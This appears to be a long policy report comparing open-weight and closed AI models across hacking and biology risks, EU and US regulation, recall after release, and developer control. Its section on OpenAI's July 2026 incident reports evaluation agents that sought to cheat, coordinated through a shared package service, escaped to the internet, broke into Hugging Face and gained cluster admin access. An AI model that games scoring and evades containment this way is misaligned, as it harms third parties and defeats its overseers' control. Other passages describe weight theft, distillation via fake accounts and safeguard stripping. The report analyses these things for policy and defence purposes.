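Price also affects risk. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help with a task that DeepSeek sometimes completes, but not with one that it can't do at all.

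A lag gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", when they can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders use this time well, attackers with an open-weight model that arrives four months later will find fewer flaws to exploit. So the same lag can leave a company at low or high risk, depending on whether it spent those months on repairs.

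### Attack and defence in hacking

There is now strong evidence that an open-weight model can build real attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see a security fix in the code before users receive the update. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers gave the model one version of the browser and the public code changes made since. The model identified which changes fixed security flaws and used those flaws to attack the older version. If a victim opened a malicious web page, the attack could read any file on the victim's computer.

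This worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took 12 to 48 hours. Each also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model found every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after they spent around $100,000.

Epoch's experiment shows what GLM-5.3 can do but doesn't measure its marginal risk. Expert hackers could already turn published fixes into attacks, so GLM-5.3 probably adds risk by making this cheaper and reducing the skill it takes. Estimating the added risk would require knowing what the same attacks cost a human team or a person using a closed model. The experiment also had no real victims. Still, the low estimate of 2024 would be hard to repeat without new evidence.

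Released models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after Claude had refused much of the work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

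GLM-5.3 may suit defenders better still, because it compares better with closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. When the models had to build attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. However, the Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 could already exploit flaws well enough to be dangerous.

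Z.ai also used its systems to look for flaws in open-source software and reported 2,436 in 269 projects. It found them before it released GLM-5.3's weights, so the result is evidence that capable models help defenders, but not that public weights do. Anthropic or OpenAI could do similar work with a closed model.

The release may even have made those flaws more dangerous for a time. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August and delayed the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At launch, only 53 of the flaws were public, and Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects about thousands of others. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then use them to look for the same flaws, and volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to fix everything in two weeks.

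Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right, but about different defenders. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox once and send the update to everyone, so a single discovery protects a huge number of people. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't easily update, so knowing about a flaw may not help it.

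Both the Firefox experiment and Z.ai's search suggest that fixing vulnerabilities quickly matters more than having the better model. Epoch recommends that software developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. This would help against attackers using either open or closed models.

Public weights are most useful to defenders in Hugging Face's position, since a large software company can often get a closed model of similar ability months earlier. So the claim that broad access helps defenders against hacking is partly true, but the evidence doesn't show that it helps them more than it helps attackers.

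### What a laboratory trial found about biology

AISI says its results can't support conclusions about anything except hacking. An important difference with biology is that someone who wants to make a virus has to succeed in a laboratory, whereas a hacker can do everything on a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without any teaching. Together the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from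 its genetic sequence, but the participants worked only with harmless material.

The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, though only after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

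The models helped most with written procedures but were often wrong about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Participants in both groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

This trial came close to measuring marginal risk directly, because it compared people who had AI with people who had everything else online. But so few people finished the main tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with results like these would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

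The participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, which would make success easier for them than for a real attacker. But they were beginners, so the trial is weak evidence of how much a model would help someone with scientific training, who could notice the model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

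All the models in the trial were closed, but with their classifiers off they were a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of similar ability. Open-weight models have since reached that level, at least in general ability. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in April. Both OpenAI models were available in the trial. The results may therefore be a fair guide to open-weight models from early 2026, but they are a worse guide to Kimi K3.

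Newer evidence on biology is less direct. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind closed models came from tests of the model alone. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. The trial is a good reason not to treat such results as proof that a beginner could succeed in a laboratory.

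### Whether defenders could keep up in biology

Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. In his Anthropic statement, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid vaccines. The programme was exceptionally fast, but the virus killed a great many people before most of the public could get a vaccine.

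Most beginners in the trial failed even with AI, which gives some reason to doubt the first half of his argument as applied to the models of 2025. The trial doesn't test the second half, and neither does Hugging Face's experience, because the company could investigate an attack in hours and repair its own systems, whereas there is no similar way to update people's immune systems.

The most promising answer to Amodei is that society could stop an attack before it needs a vaccine. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that stronger defences may be possible at later stages. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying. These checks would work whichever model an attacker had used, but they would be reliable only if nearly every supplier made them.

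## What can be enforced once weights are public

Governments can still govern open-weight models to some extent, because many rules, such as checks on DNA orders, apply to something other than the downloaded copy. They can regulate the stages before release and the companies that store, run and use the model afterwards. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that copies spread across mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks.

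### Six points at which a rule can act

| Stage | What a government can demand | Effect of releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Reports on large training runs, rules about data | Leaves the power unchanged, since the developer still needs chips, staff and data |
| Testing before release | Tests for dangerous abilities | Leaves the power unchanged, but the tests have to allow for later tampering |
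| Publication | Delay, conditions or a refusal | Removes the power for that model once the files are out |
| Hosting | Takedowns by download sites, limits on cloud services | Weakens the power, especially over small models |
| Modification | Duties for people who retrain the model | Removes most of the power, since nobody sees private fine-tuning |
| Use | Penalties for crimes, rules for businesses | Weakens the power, since users can avoid logs and filters |

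The larger an open-weight model is, the more a government can control its use through the companies that host it. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that most users have to rely on a company to run it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI, can offer Chinese open-weight models. An order to those companies would affect most of K3's lawful American users. The same order would have little effect on the use of gpt-oss-20b, which runs on some home computers.

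A law could require download sites to take down "abliterated" models, whose makers have stripped out the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations says that Hugging Face carries thousands of them. Removing them would deter some casual users, but not anyone willing to spend ten minutes stripping the safeguards from an ordinary copy.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests that governments might limit dangerous modifications better by controlling specialised data than by controlling models, because the data needed to make a model dangerous is often harder to get. This fits the experiments with filtered training data, but controlling data wouldn't help with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and only refuses to share it.

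Licences are a weak way to control how people use a model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, according to Özcan and colleagues. Licences and most laws about use can still restrain a company that has assets and a reputation to lose. For example, a bank that runs a downloaded model has to obey banking law, and regulators can easily locate it.

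### What the EU AI Act asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for open models. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a download counts as placing a model on the market, and the rules also cover companies outside the EU. On paper, then, the Act applies to Moonshot even though it publishes from Beijing.

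The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, gives providers four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and show it to the authorities on request.
- They must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

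Providers of open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission's FAQ adds that open-source providers from outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so the Act's definition of open source is looser than the strict one. But the Commission also says that the licence must not involve monetisation, a condition some open-weight models may not meet. For example, Amazon's licence for Ergo restricts resale by larger companies, so Amazon may not be able to claim the exemption.

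The exemption ends if a model presents systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) describes these risks as specific to the most advanced models. Recital 104, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), treats the exemption as relief from transparency duties and says that transparency and an open licence aren't sufficient reasons to excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk. That seems right, since publishing the weights gives outsiders some of the information that documentation would provide but doesn't make a dangerous ability safer.

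Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, the Commission can establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, or designate a model after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act also presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission uses a lower guideline of $10^{23}$ FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

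A common rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, below both thresholds. A model that uses 55 billion weights per token, as Ergo does, would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens.

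A provider whose model passes the higher threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. If that fails, the provider has to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse.

Some of these duties don't suit open weights. Guarding a file against theft is pointless once anyone can download it, and after an incident the provider can't correct other people's copies. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly allows for this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recognizes that developers have difficulty monitoring open models after release, and encourages them to build in safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and warn its users. So for open models, the Act has most of its effect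 before publication.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are still largely untested on open weights. Fines will probably work better on Mistral, which is based in the EU, than on a foreign developer that uploads its weights and sells nothing in the EU.

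### When someone who modifies a model takes on duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the fine-tuning would have to use more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Developers don't always disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that a modifier who doesn't know the figure becomes a provider after using more than a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other. This can be much stricter than the usual limit, which is a third of the original training compute. If the original training took $5 \times 10^{26}$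 FLOP, a modifier who knew this could use 50 times as much compute before becoming a provider as one who didn't.

A modifier that counts as a new provider has to document only its changes and the new data it used. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that go with that risk, including notifying the Commission.

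The one-third threshold is a sensible way to protect ordinary developers. Without it, the makers of more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives might all need legal advice. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the original training tokens, so it would have had to be 600 times as long to reach one third. Removing a model's refusals takes even less compute. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and shares the result will therefore almost never become a provider under this rule.

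A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also cover many harmless fine-tunes. A rule against distributing models that someone has deliberately stripped of safeguards would be more precise. It would need an exception for researchers, since lie-detection experiments also depend on sharing models trained to misbehave. It would cover only shared models, because nobody can see what people keep on their own machines.

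### American policy

The United States has mostly favoured release. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the evidence in case restrictions became justified. President Biden had requested the study in a 2023 executive order, which also required developers of advanced models to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable American framework specifically governed open-weight models.

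In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. On 4 August officials told the large AI companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a wire report carried by CNA. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and the government had not published the rules. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that the exemption covers Chinese models and calls it a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

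Testing before release matters most for the models the exemption leaves out, because their developers can't repair them afterwards. The government can still test a model after release without asking anyone, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but that is too late to stop publication. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued, in remarks quoted by The Straits Times, that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be out of date within 48 hours. That may be a fair objection to detailed technical standards, but it is a weak reason not to offer developers of open models the same voluntary test.

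Some officials have instead wanted to restrict Chinese models. Besides the trade blacklist, the American Action Forum mentions official warnings about Chinese labs and speculation about an executive order limiting which open models government agencies may use. The government could easily enforce such an order, because it controls what its agencies run.

A restriction on Chinese models would do little about criminals, who can ignore it. But the Manhattan Institute also describes dangers to the models' users, which a restriction could reduce. CAISI found in 2025 that attackers could hijack AI agents built on DeepSeek about 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A company that stopped using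 DeepSeek would avoid both problems. Openness doesn't seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes a milder approach. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026), and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. According to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering risks such as censorship, data theft and help with biological or chemical weapons.

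Global Times' *GT Voice*, an editorial in Chinese state media, accuses the bill of double standards. The criticism is fair on weapons, because an American model that could help someone make a virus would be just as dangerous as a foreign one. Evans's office says the department would compare Chinese models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but describes the risk assessments as covering only foreign models. The office doesn't mention any power to block a release, so the bill would mainly produce information.

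Others want the government to bring about better American open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that developing safer ones should be a national priority because otherwise China will dominate the field. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to labs that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them. This would give the government some influence over publication without a ban, but only over companies that want the protection.

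A broader federal bill would require testing and auditing for some companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that covers developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. These duties fall on the developer, so releasing the weights wouldn't make them harder to enforce.

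The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop frontier models. California passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025. Whether it covers a developer depends on training compute and, for the stricter duties, revenue, so a developer can't escape it by publishing the weights. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says that states could still regulate models after deployment. This split works poorly for open-weight models, because states would lose power over development, where releasing the weights doesn't affect enforcement, and keep it over use, where release makes enforcement harder.

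### China's rules, and whether rivals could check each other

China's rules for generative AI, in place since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that regulators have also taken an interest in the specific risks of open models. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

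Loke and Casper think open-weight models are a promising subject for an agreement between China and the United States, because neither country would have to trust the other's reports. Suppose both agreed that no developer may publish a model that scores above a certain level on a test of weapons-related biology. When Moonshot released a model, American officials could download it, fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible, and run the test themselves. Chinese officials could do the same with Meta's models. To test a closed model, either country's officials would have to rely on an API, which might give them a different model from the one other customers get.

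This advantage applies only to published models. Testing K3 can't show whether Moonshot or the Chinese army has a stronger secret model, the kind Amodei worries about most. Even with a published model, testers might fail to bring out its full abilities, and they couldn't rule out every backdoor.

The checks would also come too late to prevent a violation, because testers could download the weights only once they were public. An agreement might work better if each country tested its own models before release and shared the results. The other country could repeat the tests after release, so a government that had lied would risk getting caught. This could discourage cheating on later models, though it wouldn't undo a release that had already happened.

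Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts rather than a treaty. They also warn that either government might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies. Public weights would also help with this problem, since independent researchers in other countries could repeat a disputed test.

### A dangerous ability found a month after release

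Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model on 1 March. On 1 April, a university team finds that after a day of fine-tuning, the model can write working attacks on software many hospitals use. By then, people have downloaded the model a million times and published 200 altered versions.

The developer can take down its own copy, stop serving the model through its API, and publish a replacement without the ability, if it knows how to make one. If it released the model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, it can't withdraw permission to use the copies people already have, because that licence is irrevocable. It would do better to warn the hospitals' software supplier, the main hosts and the government before publishing a detailed notice, because attackers could learn from the notice which model to download and what to do with it.

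A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's original weights and use their hash to block exact copies. To find altered versions, it would have to compare weights or check the parent model listed for each upload. Removing these copies would make the model much harder to find for people who don't already have it, but it wouldn't affect torrents or copies on private disks.

Cloud companies that offer the model as a service can switch it off for all their customers within hours. They have less control over customers who rent bare machines and load the model themselves. The company may not know what is running on those machines, though it could close an account after a complaint. Losing access to the clouds would stop most attackers if the model needs 64 AI chips, but few if it fits on a laptop.

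Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce the danger if an evaluation has raised serious concerns about systemic risk. A car maker can recall a car because it can usually find the owners, who want a safe car, but a criminal who has downloaded a useful model has no reason to give it back. Recalling a model whose weights are public would therefore mean, in practice, that the developer stopped distributing it.

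American regulators might eventually gain a stronger power under a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order could take a closed model offline almost at once, as the export-control order against Anthropic did. Once a model's weights are public, it could at most affect the developer, download sites and cloud providers.

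Regulators could achieve more by protecting the hospitals. They could make sure the supplier fixes its software, press hospitals to install the update, and ask them to disconnect any machine that can't be updated. If the ability concerned biological viruses instead, regulators would have fewer quick options, though they could alert the companies that make DNA to order.

If the developer had offered the model only through its own service for the first month and let researchers fine-tune it there, the university team could have found the ability while every copy was still on the developer's machines. Moonshot and Z.ai waited two weeks or less before publishing the weights of K3 and GLM-5.3, which would have been too short a delay in this example.

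## Whether keeping weights closed keeps a model under control

A developer that holds every copy of its model can repair or withdraw it, but somebody first has to notice a problem and decide to act. People who say a closed model is under control may mean that the developer controls the users, that the developer controls the model, or that the public controls the developer. Closed weights directly provide only control over users, because users have to send their requests to the developer's servers. Events in 2026 tested all three kinds of control.

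### What Anthropic sees of its users

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This shows that the company enforces its rules on a large scale, but not how much misuse it fails to catch.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. All of the research could also have served medicine or public health. But the scientists hid their locations because Anthropic doesn't serve their regions, and some of the work had links to military or state programmes.

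| What the user was working on | What Anthropic's filter did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked it | Anthropic banned the accounts behind the request, and the operator was back within days |
| A plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked the high-risk work on stronger models | The user spent weeks getting help from two of Anthropic's weakest models |
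| A grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Let it through | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venoms, with software to design new ones | Mostly let it through | Anthropic banned the account for coming from an unsupported region |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through | Anthropic banned the accounts for the same reason |

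The first case shows what monitoring can do and where it fails. The blocked request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Nobody would have seen that request if the platform had run a downloaded model, and CBS News makes the same point about the whole disclosure. But the platform's developer responded by using more permissive models for the requests that Claude refused. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its later documents, which described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms.

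Some of the platform's traffic went through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store conversations. A hospital may have good reasons to want this, but not storing conversations removes most of what an investigator would look at. A closed-weight developer that promises this gives up part of the oversight that closed weights make possible.

In the last two cases, the filter worked as Anthropic designed it, to stop beginners from making known weapons. These users were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that no filter can tell such users apart by their requests, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biology is to vet the people who ask for it. This conclusion suits a company that sells access, but the evidence supports it.

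Bans can also come too late. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. Another user, who was designing software to jam air defences, ran a second model on a private network alongside Claude, so Anthropic could see only part of the project.

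These cases are good evidence that a closed-weight developer can detect and interrupt some misuse. They don't show how much misuse Anthropic catches, because it chose them as notable examples and the report doesn't include the misuse it missed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested, in an unusually closed setting, whether a developer controls its own model. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and outside users played no part in the break-in.

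OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and they used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

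Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR and the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. But they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had reached those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

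OpenAI's technical report shows how long it took the company to understand what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity. They decided that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused. They closed the flaws they found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
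- From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about strange activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it connected this activity to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Because the weights were closed, OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but on 27 June its staff saw some of what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

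OpenAI says that its usual protections would have helped. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and software made OpenAI's models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim doesn't show what the July version would have caught. Nobody had turned that monitoring on for the original tests.

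Once OpenAI understood the problem, closed weights made a large difference. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had shut down the prototype and the other internal models in its family and restricted access to their weights. On 29 July it found another model from that family still in use and shut it down too. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have stopped its own agents but not anyone else's. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

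Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents with their own models, so the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI.

### Theft of the weights

A developer can also lose control of a model if someone steals its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to do this and defined five levels of security. The lowest level is enough to keep out amateurs, and the highest can withstand the best hackers of the most capable governments, even when the theft is a top priority for them. The researchers expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

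Developers have since made weights harder to carry away. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. This works because a model's file is so large. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. If only 10 megabytes could leave each second, copying them would take

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{7} \text{ bytes per second}} = 200{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

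or a little over two days, which gives the developer time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each would need about 14 hours.

OpenAI's July incident suggests that developers need to plan for theft of weights by AI agents inside their networks, as well as by human intruders from outside. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached passwords and keys stored in its cloud. The cluster ran the virtual machines for tests, so controlling it did not by itself give the agents the weights. OpenAI says it is placing tighter controls on access to weights.

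Stealing a model's weights is as hard to reverse as releasing them, but stolen weights may not spread as far. A government that stole them would probably keep them secret. Criminals might then never get them, but independent researchers and people defending their own systems wouldn't either.

### Copying abilities through an API

A limit on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let its answers out. Anthropic's report accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, and gives figures for five of them:

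| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

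(The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days.) The other two are SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which it says set up a shell company to resell access and probably collected the conversations.

Anthropic says the laboratories accessed Claude through thousands of fake accounts, often using stolen payment cards or access keys. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone.

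Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days. If so, people who chose to use an open-weight model through its developer's service got a closed one, and their data went to a company they hadn't chosen. Outsiders could in principle test for this by comparing the service's answers with those of the published weights.

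Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence, so the laboratories' side of the dispute matters. Moonshot had already denied the US government's accusation in July. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was behind the accounts, but outsiders can't examine its logs, and it reports that different laboratories sometimes used the same resellers, which must make attribution harder. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies.

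According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. This accusation has less support than the general claim that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. Anthropic reports that the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models. It describes one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

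If Anthropic is right about most of this, distillation passes abilities from closed models to open ones, without Claude's safeguards, because several of these laboratories publish their models. Anthropic adds that a distilled model can become better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even if the copied conversations hardly mention those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning. The report gives no data for this finding.

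As a defense against distillation, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen conversations less useful for training. But this also removes some of the best evidence outside researchers could use to check whether Claude is being deceptive.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a closed model switched off within hours. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received an order to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed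 the order came from the Commerce Department.

The order didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no practical way to separate its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was new.

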